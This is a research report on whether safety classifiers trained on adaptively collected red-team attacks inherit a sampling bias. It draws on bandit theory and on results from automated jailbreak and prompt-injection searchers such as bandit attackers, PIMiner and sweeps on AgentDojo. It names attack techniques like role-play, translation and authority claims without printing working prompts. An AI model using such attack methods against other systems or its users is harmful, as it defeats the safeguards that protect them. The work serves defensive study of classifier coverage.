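# Whether safety classifiers inherit a sampling bias from adaptively collected red-team attacks

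## How red-team attacks become training data for safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system as harmful or acceptable. Companies use these classifiers with chatbots and AI agents because models trained to refuse harmful requests still sometimes comply. Many of the harmful examples a classifier learns from come from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before others do. Red-teamers, human or automated, tend to return to the kinds of attack that have already worked, which may leave the classifier weak against the kinds they passed over.

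The attacks fall into two broad types. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model give content it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. A classifier can be trained on many attacks of one type and none of the other. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a study of agents connected to online business software, compared its own classifier with four open-source ones, none of which had been trained on injections that reach the agent through a tool's response.

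A finer unit is the attack family, a group of attacks that work in the same way. Asking a model to play a character is one family, and translating the request into a language the model handles less well is another. A thousand rewordings of a role-play attack still belong to one family. There is no official list of families, and the boundaries depend on who draws them. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a clustering algorithm on the tactics that had succeeded against one model and got nine clusters.

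### Once round the loop

The cycle of attack and repair is older than today's chatbots. *Active Attacks* (2025) traces it to "build-break-fix" rounds, in which people looked for a dialogue model's failures and its developers patched them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a language model as the attacker and a classifier to do the scoring. The steps have stayed much the same. An attacker (a person, a script or a model) picks an attack, and the target model (the model under attack during data collection) responds. A judge scores the outcome, the transcript is stored, and the developer later trains a model on the stored transcripts.

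In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, who tried to make an assistant behave badly in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the pairwise choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, then used that model to help train safer assistants.

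*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety classifier that Meta built from the same collection. The researchers kept only the opening message of each conversation and had one of Meta's models write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. An in-house red team then labelled the messages and replies, producing 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The attacks that a few hundred crowdworkers thought of trying on Anthropic's models in 2022 therefore shaped a classifier that Meta released at the end of 2023 for anyone to use with any model.

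Developers can also harden the target model itself by training it to resist the stored attacks that defeated it. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta using data from red-team exercises for fine-tuning and other safety training, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model whose prompt injections were used to train GPT-5.6. Much of the direct evidence on narrow attack data is about hardened models. A hardened model has to produce a good answer, while a safety classifier only has to recognise a bad exchange, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

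### Where selection enters

The sampling policy is the rule, explicit or not, that a person or program follows in choosing the next attack. It is written in code in an automated system, while in a human campaign it is a mixture of instructions, habit and pay. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers per set of five conversations, which made reusing a template a sensible policy, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers did so repeatedly. Organisers also have sampling policies. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists known problem areas from earlier content policy among the factors that can set a campaign's priorities, so past findings can influence where the next team looks.

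An attack's propensity is the probability that the sampling policy chose it. A script that draws at random from a list of 200 attacks gives each one a propensity of 0.5% per draw. If the policy learns from results, the propensities shift after every trial. When a person writes the attacks, propensities exist only in principle, because no one can say how likely a crowdworker was to think of one trick rather than another. This makes the standard statistical corrections for uneven sampling hard to apply, since they start from the propensity.

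The next filter decides which transcripts survive. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, a system that repeatedly attacks and hardens a model, write this step as a formula. Let R be all the pairs (x, y) of an attack x and the target's reply y in one round. The attack set for training is then

D = { (x, y) in R : Unsafe(x, y) = 1 }.

Red-team datasets commonly keep only successful attacks, which excludes every attack that the target resisted. Some datasets keep the failures too. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated only about 35% of their attempts successful, and Ganguli and colleagues kept the unsuccessful ones as well. Llama Guard's developers used prompts from this dataset but discarded the original replies, so whether an attack had worked in 2022 did not affect whether its prompt entered their training set.

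When a dataset keeps only successful attacks, its contents depend heavily on the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same model replies. On 1,040 replies to one automated attack, the share of successes ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One author labelled the same replies by hand and counted 48 successes. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of them, and 23 of those 35 answered requests for misinformation, a category that classifier does not have. One person's labels are a weak standard, but the problem for data collection does not depend on the exact count. If such a judge selects the attacks for a dataset, it will leave out those misinformation attacks, however often they are tried and succeed. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and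 colleagues reviewed, 39 use a classifier as judge, so one classifier's gaps can pass to another that is trained on the attacks it selected.

The choice of harmless examples also matters, and it gets less attention than it should. A classifier learns to separate attacks from the harmless examples in its training data, so the features it treats as signs of an attack depend on those examples. Llama Guard's 7,228 "safe" prompts come from the same attack collection as its unsafe ones; they are innocuous opening lines from people who had set out to provoke a model. *AgentRedBench* takes its harmless class from ordinary runs of its agent scenarios, plus synthetic examples. One of the training methods available to Zheng and colleagues pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar pattern, which makes it harder for a model to rely on surface features. Markov, Zhang and colleagues, who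 built OpenAI's moderation classifier, warn in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) that unbalanced data can teach a classifier to flag a phrase or sentence template whatever its content.

Some classifiers depend much less on the loop. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from written rules about permitted and forbidden content and has a language model generate examples to match. The developers add harmless material from contractors and further attacks that a model writes from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. Selection therefore happens mostly through the choice of rules and known techniques. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still trains on synthetic data, but in one version the developers used red-team data to set the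 threshold of a first-stage classifier, so that it would flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-team collections.

### Reward and information

The multi-armed bandit is a standard statistical model for making choices under uncertainty when each choice also provides information. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull costs money and provides information only about the machine played. The gambler can exploit, by playing the machine with the best record so far, or explore, by trying one with a poor or short record in case it is better than it looks. Red-teaming can be modeled this way, with attack families as the arms, each attack as a pull, and a failure of the target model as the payout.

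Zymet and colleagues built a version of this with finer arms, which combine about 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics. In each trial, their program draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network predicts how well each would do, with more random variation where it has less data. The top scorer becomes the instruction for an attacker model, the target responds, a judge evaluates the response, and the program updates the network with the result. Over 10,000 trials against a small open model, Mistral-7B, random combinations succeeded 25% of the time. The bandit reached 36% when the researchers set it to explore more and 57% when they set it to exploit. The program bars a combination from reuse once it has worked, but each success also raises the network's predictions for similar combinations, so removing exact repeats does not stop the search from staying within one family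 of attacks.

Such systems reward successful attacks, which is also what the field usually measures. Of the 76 papers reviewed by Wan and colleagues, 66 report an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the target model fails, and 11 measure how varied the attacks were.

*Active Learning* (2020), a survey, defines active learning as adaptively selecting samples to label, with the aim of training an accurate predictor at limited cost. In the textbook case, points on a line are negative to the left of a hidden threshold and positive to the right. The learner requests the label of the midpoint, discards the half that the label settles, and repeats. Ten labels narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of the line, whereas random sampling would need hundreds or thousands. The midpoint is the best choice because its label is the one the learner cannot predict,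 and paying for a label it could have guessed wastes money.

A bandit algorithm that exploits does nearly the opposite of active learning, since it returns to the arm with the highest estimated reward. Red-teaming that seeks successful attacks is closer to active search. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) describes this task as finding the members of one important class as quickly as possible, as in fraud detection and drug discovery. According to *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020), active learning picks examples to reduce the model's error, while active search picks them to maximise the number of positives found. A list of successful attacks is a good result for active search, but it may cause problems if a developer treats it as if active learning had selected it.

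Red-teaming also rewards attacks that make the target model fail, although the resulting data is used to train a classifier. An attack that defeats the target may be so blatant that a classifier can learn to detect it from a handful of examples, while one that fails against the target may still evade the classifier. The usual practice of spending a limited labelling budget on successful attacks is defensible while the classifier protects the same target against the same attackers, because those attacks cause the harm. The case for it weakens once a new model replaces the target, because an attack that failed against the old model may succeed against the new one.

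OpenAI collected training data for its moderation classifier with the aim of both representing real traffic and finding rare violations, though it sampled ordinary user traffic, not red-team attacks. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, so random sampling alone would have found almost no examples. They used three samplers. The first drew texts at random, to keep part of the data faithful to real traffic. The second drew texts that the current classifier scored as likely violations, and the third drew texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Together they captured up to 22 times as much undesired content as random sampling alone. A red-team dataset that keeps only successful attacks roughly resembles the second sampler's output and lacks the data the other two would provide.

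### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In security, an adaptive attacker studies a defence and adjusts to it. In statistics, adaptive collection means gathering data with a sampling policy that depends on earlier outcomes. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse, but either can occur alone. If a team runs each of 100 attack families exactly 50 times and lets its attacker rephrase freely within every conversation, the attacker adapts, but the team has fixed each family's share of the data in advance. A script that sends only prewritten prompts, but sends more of them from whichever family has been succeeding, collects data adaptively even though no attacker is adjusting to the defence.

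This report uses "adaptive" in the statistical sense. Adaptive collection can cause bias even in simple settings. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that, under natural conditions, the plain average of adaptively collected results comes out too low. For example, a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments with promising early results will, on average, understate how well each treatment works.

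### The hypothesis as three claims

Tunnel-vision bias is a classifier's hypothesised weakness on attack families that were undersampled because the sampling policy favoured successful attacks. It is a practical problem only if three things are true, and each needs separate evidence.

For a classifier to inherit a sampling bias from adaptive red-teaming, the search for successful attacks must concentrate on a few attack families and leave others rare or absent. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives some reason to expect this, observing that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that do not work. But the attacks can stay varied if many families succeed about equally often, or if developers keep repairing the target, so that the best attacks stop working and the search has to try others.

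The claim most open to doubt is that the classifier inherits the narrowness of the red-team attacks, because modern classifiers start from language models trained on a very wide range of text. Such a classifier may detect a dangerous request inside a disguise that was not in its training data. A classifier that checks the target model's output may not need to detect the disguise if the harmful answer is in plain words.

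For the weakness to last, ordinary tests must also miss it, since a developer who can see a gap can collect data to fill it. When test and training attacks come from the same collection, a family of attacks that is rare in the training set is also rare in the test set. Inan and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned three quarters of their collection to training and the rest to testing. Meta's *Llama 2* team tracked how often a new candidate model withstood prompts that had broken earlier versions, and Ahmad and colleagues describe using red-teamers' prompts as seeds for OpenAI's automated evaluations. Such tests are good at catching old failures that return, but an attack family that no red-teamer tried cannot lower their scores.

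## Why success-seeking search neglects some kinds of attack

Suppose a red team can choose between two attack families whose success rates it does not know. Family A succeeds against the target model 40% of the time and family B 60%. The team tries each family once and then follows a greedy rule, always using the family with the higher average success rate so far. A succeeds on its first try with probability 0.4 and B fails with probability 0.4, so in 16% of campaigns (0.4 × 0.4) the team sees A succeed and B fail. B's average is then 0. A's average will fall from 100% towards 40% as the team keeps using it, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one success, so the team never tries B again.

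This is lock-out, and it happens in more than 16% of campaigns. In another 24%, both first tries fail, and the team chooses between the families by coin toss until an attack succeeds. It then abandons the other family. A succeeds first in 40% of these campaigns, which adds 9.6 percentage points. Greedy search therefore permanently drops the more effective family in at least a quarter of all campaigns.

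Bandit theory measures performance by regret, the reward lost compared with playing the best arm every time. Lock-out does no harm by this measure when it removes the weaker family, as it does in the 36% of campaigns where B succeeds at once and A fails. But a training set loses examples whichever family is locked out. In those campaigns, the record contains only one failed attempt at A, even though A works two times in five, and a dataset that keeps only successes contains no examples of A.

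More results do not correct the mistake. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when a greedy rule can get stuck. The rule is safe only if knowing a weaker arm's true average is enough to prove it weaker. A team stuck on A learns that A succeeds 40% of the time. If it also knew that the two rates add up to 100%, it could deduce that B is better. Without such knowledge, A's 40% rate is consistent with B succeeding 60% of the time or 20% of the time. Slivkins and colleagues call the 20% case a decoy, and no number of further attacks from family A can rule it out.

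The chance that greedy search gets stuck can be very small, and it does well in some settings, such as when a linear model predicts success from the circumstances of each trial and those circumstances vary enough. The neural network that Zymet and colleagues used similarly uses the results of tried combinations to predict how untried ones will do, but the guarantee for the linear model does not extend to it.

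A longer trial period only partly prevents lock-out. If the team tries each family ten times before switching to the greedy rule, B fails all ten tries in only about one in 9,500 campaigns. But the greedy rule abandons B whenever it falls behind, and A leads after ten tries each in about 13% of campaigns. Sometimes A's average later drops far enough for the team to try B again. In about 5% of campaigns, however, B succeeds at most three times in the trial, and A's average, which settles near 40%, may never drop that low. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that the probability of lock-out remains substantial even when the greedy rule starts with many samples of each arm.

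Their model describes a crowd of customers who read one another's reviews, and it also fits red-teamers who share a log of results. Each person makes one choice, sees the whole history and picks whatever looks best, without exploring for the benefit of those who come later. The crowd can settle on the worse option even when people are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic about options with few trials. No level of pessimism helps, but optimism reduces the losses considerably if even a small fraction of the crowd judges each option by the top of its plausible range. A few red-teamers who stay optimistic about attacks that have fallen out of favor may therefore help the team more than their own success rates indicate.

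Real red-teamers usually get several tries, which gives them a reason to experiment early in a session. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) studied this case in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, with a small penalty for each try. Lock-out still had a positive probability in every version of the problem they analysed, even when only a person's best result counted, as it might for someone who needs a single success to report. The proof assumes that everyone can see all earlier results. The case where people see only some of them remains open, so it is unclear how far a red team could protect itself by limiting what its members see of each other's results.

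### What exploration rules guarantee

Standard bandit algorithms avoid permanent lock-out by including some exploration. They respond differently to the bad start described above, with one success for A and one failure for B.

Epsilon-greedy picks an attack family at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest success rate so far. If that share is 10% and there are two families, B still gets at least 5% of later tries, whatever its record.

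Upper-confidence-bound algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty. In the version called UCB1, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines it, each family's score is

average + √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the planned number of trials and n is the number of times the team has tried that family. For a campaign of 1,000 trials, A starts with a score of 4.72 and B with 3.72. A gets the third trial. Its bonus then shrinks, its score falls to 3.63 at most, and B gets the fourth.

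Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. If the team starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, B has a one in six chance of getting the third trial. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) proved that the method's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of trials.

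Logarithmic regret is an excellent result for a gambler, but it means that a weaker arm gets very few tries. A classic theorem by Lai and Robbins, on which Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, build, gives the number. Over a long campaign, an optimal algorithm tries a family with success rate p about ln T / d times, where p* is the best family's rate and

d = p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*)).

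The table below applies this formula to A, B and a third family, C, that succeeds 10% of the time. The formula is exact only as the number of trials approaches infinity, so the figures for 1,000 trials are rough.

| Family | Success rate | Tries out of 1,000 | Expected successes | Expected successes with equal tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 902 | 541 | 200 |
| A | 40% | 85 | 34 | 133 |
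| C | 10% | 13 | 1 | 33 |

A developer who stores only successful attacks would get about one example of C. In a campaign ten times longer, C would still get only about 17 of 10,000 tries and yield fewer than two successes. C is rare in the stored data both because the search tries it less often and because a smaller share of those tries succeed.

The cruder algorithm, epsilon-greedy, does better by this standard if it always makes 10% of its choices at random. It would try C about 33 times in 1,000 trials and 333 times in 10,000, because every family gets a fixed minimum share of the trials, called an exploration floor. The textbook version reduces the random share over time to limit regret, which removes the floor. An algorithm that finds more successes can therefore collect a less varied dataset.

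Even optimal bandit algorithms sometimes miss the best arm for a long time. Fan and Glynn showed that the most likely cause is a run of poor results in the first few plays, after which the algorithm rarely returns to that arm. For essentially all continuous rewards, the probability that regret exceeds a large amount x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so very bad campaigns are rare but not negligible. This result is relevant to red teams whose judge gives a graded harm score, but it does not automatically carry over to judges that record only success or failure. They also found that the algorithms perform worse when successive rewards from an arm resemble one another. Red-team results probably do, since people often follow an attack with a slight variation on it.

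### Averages that come out too low or too high

Uneven sampling also distorts the estimates a team uses to plan its next campaign. Nie and colleagues proved their result about averages for sampling rules that meet two conditions:

- **Exploit.** If a rule would choose an arm when its average is low, it would also choose it when its average is higher, with everything else the same.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When a rule passes over an arm, that arm's exact results do not affect which of the others it picks.

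Greedy, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a common upper-confidence-bound algorithm all meet these conditions. Under them, the expected sample average of every arm, at any time fixed in advance, is at most the arm's true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the rule samples an arm does not depend on that arm's results. With only two arms, the first condition is enough for this result.

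Success-seeking search tries a type of attack less often after unlucky early results, so its average success rate stays too low. Lucky early results lead to more tries, which pull the average back towards the true rate.

Three trials are enough to show the effect with two attack families that each have a true success rate of 50%. The team tries each family once, then gives the third trial to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. The first two trials have four equally likely results.

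| First two tries | Expected average of the family with two tries | Average of the family with one try |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails | 75% | 0% |
| A fails, B succeeds | 75% | 0% |
| Both succeed | 75% | 100% |
| Both fail | 25% | 0% |
| Mean over all four | 62.5% | 25% |

Each family is equally likely to get the third try, so its expected average is halfway between 62.5% and 25%, or 43.75%, which is 6.25 points below the true rate of 50%. The team can still expect 1.5 successes in three tries, so its overall success rate is unbiased. The bias in the family averages comes from averaging within each campaign, which gives a family's one-try record the same weight as its two-try record.

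Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for this:

bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / expected number of tries.

In the example, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, so the bias is −0.09375/1.5 = −0.0625, or 6.25 points too low. The bias is negative if a family's average and its number of tries tend to rise together.

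Shin and colleagues object that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper, which announces a negative bias, is misleading for practitioners because the result covers only a fixed arm at a fixed time. People who run experiments also decide when to stop and which arm to report. Shin and colleagues call a sampling rule optimistic if a better result from an arm can only increase the number of times the rule samples that arm. They proved that optimistic sampling biases averages downward. A stopping rule is optimistic if better results make the experiment end sooner, and a choosing rule is optimistic if better results from an arm make it more likely to be the one reported. Optimistic stopping alone biases averages upward, and so does optimistic choosing alone.

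Red-teamers naturally tend to stop at the first success, which greatly inflates an attack family's observed success rate. If a family truly succeeds 50% of the time, its expected observed rate at the first success is 69%. If it truly succeeds 10% of the time, the expected observed rate is 26%. Choosing which family to try next based on earlier results also inflates the rate. In the three-trial example, both families succeed half the time, but the one that looked better after two tries ends with an expected observed rate of 62.5%.

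When all three effects act together, the direction of the bias depends on the attack family. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysed an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that samples until one arm has far more tries than the rest and then names it the best. An arm's sample average is too high in expectation if the algorithm chose that arm, and too low if it did not. If a red team works in a similar way, the families it dropped look safer than they are, and the family it reports as most effective looks more dangerous than it is.

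These errors are largest where there are few trials. Shin and colleagues (2019) simulated an upper-confidence-bound rule with three arms and 200 trials. The best arm's average was only 0.006 standard deviations too low, while the other two were 0.29 and 0.36 too low. Thousands of attempts give a reliable success rate for an attack family against the target tested, but four failed attempts do not, so the resulting low average is a poor reason to leave that family out of the next campaign.

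### Records that follow the search

When one campaign's records guide the next, small differences can grow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this in software that uses past crime data to decide where to send police. In their simplest model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes already on record. Any crime the officer finds goes into the record, but crimes in the other area go unrecorded.

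The model is equivalent to an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for a place. Each day someone draws a ball, visits the place it stands for and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. For a red team, each colour stands for an attack family and each ball for a successful attack in the log. This rule is less extreme than a greedy one because every family with at least one ball always has some chance of selection.

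Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that a single area ends up with more than 90% of the visits. If the rates differ at all, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate.

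This could take a long time, though. The two counts grow much like savings at 10% and 11% interest, so a red-team campaign could finish well before the smaller count became negligible next to the larger one. That would happen far sooner if the two families had success rates of 60% and 10%.

The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded drug incidents began with 609 and 379 balls, and estimated rates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it moved towards sending every patrol to the first area. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the police go, reduced the error but did not remove it. Jailbreaks reported by users and outside researchers could play a similar role in red-teaming, but these people also copy attacks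 already known to work, so their reports are less independent than the resident reports in the model.

### When the target changes

In the urn model, an area's crime rate stays the same however often the police visit. But a target model's weaknesses can change, because its developer can retrain it on the attacks that worked. The most productive family of attacks then becomes less productive, so a search for successes is more likely to move to other families.

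*Active Attacks* builds a method on this effect. It trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, with a classifier's harm score as the reward. The method periodically fine-tunes the target to refuse the successful attacks collected so far, which lowers the reward for repeating them. When the target stayed fixed, attackers tended to settle on a few easy kinds of request, even if their training objective encouraged variety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that attacks converged on a few themes when the attacker was trained alone rather than alongside an opponent that was also learning.

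Suppose that each retraining halves the success rate of the most successful attack family. B falls from 60% to 30%, so the search moves to A. A then falls from 40% to 20%, and the search returns to B. After five or six retrainings, C, at 10%, is among the most successful families left. Retraining can therefore move the search to less successful families, but it does so in order of success, so a campaign with only one or two retrainings would not reach C.

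How often the developer retrains therefore matters a great deal, because the target is fixed between retrainings and every mechanism that narrows the search operates as before. The fix must also generalise within a family of attacks to make the attacker try a different one. If the new target refuses only the exact wordings in its training data, the attacker can rephrase them and keep using the same family.

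The search also has to discard old results. Suppose B has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries when a fix stops it completely. A greedy rule that uses lifetime averages will keep choosing B for 500 more failures before B's average falls to 40%. If the rule had stopped trying A when A's average was 0, it would never return to A, because B's average will always be above 0. *Active Attacks* avoids this problem by returning the attacker to its original state after each retraining and clearing the results it was learning from.

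Retraining can also trap the search in a cycle. If training against A weakens the target's resistance to B, the search can alternate between the two indefinitely and never reach C. The campaign would still look productive because every round would bring new successes. *Active Attacks* guards against this by pooling the attacks from all rounds and training the final target on them together, so that its defences do not depend on the order in which the attacks were found.

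OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. At the end of training, OpenAI took attacks that GPT-Red had found against one model and tried them on eight others. They did not always work, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to tailor its attacks to the particular opponent. Changing the target pushes such an attacker to find different attacks, but only ones that exploit weaknesses in the models it meets. OpenAI also tested successive versions of the attacker against earlier versions of the defender on one task, and the attacker improved over training. This is modest evidence that the attacker was not cycling, because an attacker that adapted only to the latest defender would be expected to lose some of its ability against older ones.

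All of this assumes that the model under attack improves. If a developer leaves that model unchanged and uses the attacks only to train a separate classifier, the effect doesn't occur, because the same attacks keep succeeding. The effect returns if the updated classifier is part of the system under attack and an attempt counts as a success only when it gets past both the model and the classifier.

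## How concentrated collected attacks are in practice

Zymet and colleagues give the most detailed figures on narrowing. They also ran their experiment on Llama-3-70B, a Meta model that resists random combinations better than Mistral-7B does. They again compared random combinations with two versions of their bandit, which uses a form of Thompson sampling. The cautious version was set to explore more, and the aggressive version was set to exploit.

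| Choice of attack | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Average similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
| Cautious bandit | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Aggressive bandit | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |

The counts of requests and tactics include only successful attacks. The last column is an average cosine similarity. A language model turns each request into a vector, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

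The aggressive bandit's successes are much more repetitive than those of random choice. It succeeded with each of its distinct requests 4.3 times on average, whereas random choice hardly ever succeeded with the same one twice. But the aggressive bandit had five times as many successes, so it still found more distinct requests than random choice did, and over three times as many tactics. It also found more of both against the other two targets.

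Whether this makes a narrow dataset depends on how the developer selects training examples from the successful attacks. If there is room for only 876 examples, a random sample of the aggressive bandit's successes would contain at most about 630 distinct requests, and fewer if some requests recur much more than others. Random search supplies 864 distinct requests. But a developer who keeps one success per request gets 1,052 examples from the aggressive bandit, more than random search yields from the same number of trials.

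Removing repeated requests would not remove all of the narrowing. If the repeats are spread evenly, two successes picked at random share a request less than once in 1,000 pairs, which is far too rare to raise the average similarity from 0.146 to 0.240. Most of the rise must come from requests that are worded differently but similar in subject. The cautious bandit largely avoided this narrowing. It had 77% more successes than random choice and the largest number of distinct requests of the three methods, with almost the same similarity score as random choice, so adaptive collection does not have to be narrow.

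The aggressive bandit narrowed what the attacks asked for much more than how they asked. Against Mistral-7B, it used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, compared with about 500 for random choice. Zymet and colleagues infer that the target models have defences against particular kinds of request but not particular kinds of tactic. Because an attack family is defined by how its attacks work, the small drop in tactic variety makes the experiment weaker evidence for tunnel-vision bias. The bias could still be present, since several hundred of the 480 differently worded tactics could be versions of role-play.

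When Zymet and colleagues gave the attacker three tactics per attack instead of one, an aggressive bandit's successes against Llama-3.3-70B fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but its distinct requests rose from 1,900 to 2,725 and their similarity fell from 0.240 to 0.170. They also ran an aggressive bandit trained on Mistral-7B against Llama-3-70B without retraining it. It succeeded 25% of the time, nearly three times as often as random choice. Its requests had a similarity of 0.266, making them less varied than those of the bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself, so the biases a search learns on one target can carry over to another.

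### Prompt injections

Automated searches for prompt injections also narrow in the methods they use. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks AI agents with an exploring component, which looks for new vulnerabilities, and an exploiting component, which develops promising leads. The exploiting component alone succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the exploring component alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Together they succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. A team that chose between the two single-component versions by attack success rate would pick the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

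*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites this comparison as an example of success rates hiding poor coverage, but it is limited evidence about attack families. He et al. restricted the exploiting component to candidates that the system had listed before its first attack, so part of the gap comes from the set-up. They also count each new combination of harmful consequence, injection method and entry point for the injected text as a unique vulnerability, and the full system's 96 vulnerabilities used only six injection methods.

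The second figure Damianakis and Psounis cite comes from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attacker called PIMiner. PIMiner starts with an empty library and files each successful injection under a strategy, adding a new strategy only when no existing one describes how the attack worked. After training against four models, it had seven strategies. Two of them, with 50 and 29 examples, held about 80% of all the examples, and the other five had between one and eight each. Wang and colleagues list training guardrail models, another term for safety classifiers, among the uses for successful attacks of this kind.

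These counts reflect how often PIMiner used each strategy as well as how effective it was, although Wang and colleagues take them to reflect effectiveness. PIMiner consults the library, including its past successes, when it picks strategies for the next case, much as each recorded success in the urn model makes another visit more likely. The mix of strategies also changes with the target. Eighteen of the 29 examples of the second most common strategy came from GPT-5-nano, and all eight examples of another came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a library built against GPT-5-nano alone would have lacked that strategy.

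The most direct test is by Damianakis and Psounis, who ran two search policies on the same attack engine. They used a taxonomy that divides prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. One policy, the sweep, tries an injection of every sub-technique and then reworks those that fail. The other takes a single attack that already works fairly well and keeps rewriting it. Both targeted the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting succeeded in 67% of scenarios and the sweep in 43%. But the rewritten attacks covered 20 techniques, compared with 31 for the sweep, and 99% of the successful rewrites kept at least one technique from the original attack.

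The table adds three competing attackers, each at its largest budget. Climbing the Hill trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its injections step by step.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| Rewriting one attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
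| Climbing the Hill | 87.4% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three of four task sets) | 5 | 21 | 38 |

The rivals' successes also rely heavily on a few techniques. More than 99% of those from Climbing the Hill include a claim of authority, and PIMiner's three most common techniques appear in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. In the sweep, no technique appears in more than 72%. But the narrowing differs between attackers. The three rivals together covered 28 techniques, six more than the best of them alone, so a developer who pooled their attacks would recover much of the missing variety. Damianakis and Psounis mention that OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

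Pooling several runs of the same search may help less. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, ran many copies of an exploratory search against GPT-4o-mini, each with a different random starting point. About 20 copies found four types of attack, and 100 copies found 54 attacks but still only four types. When they added a simple keyword filter, the copies found just one type, the one the filter failed to block. These are small numbers from one old model, and the same method produced anywhere from 0 to 16 security alerts depending on the starting point. The types also describe what the agent did, such as writing a file, rather than how the attack got it to do so.

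### Attacks written by people

Human collections can be just as uneven. About 50 of some 300 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected in 2022. Those workers averaged over 600 attacks each, against about 30 for everyone else. Most of the dataset therefore reflects the habits of a few dozen people, and other developers, including Llama Guard's, went on to use it. Nearly half of the attacks also targeted a single model, because Anthropic wanted that model's replies for training.

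The instructions discouraged repetition. Workers had to describe their plan before each attack and keep each attack to one topic, and they usually covered five topics in a set. Some still reused templates, and being paid per set encouraged this. Only the 17 workers from the freelancing site Upwork were paid by the hour.

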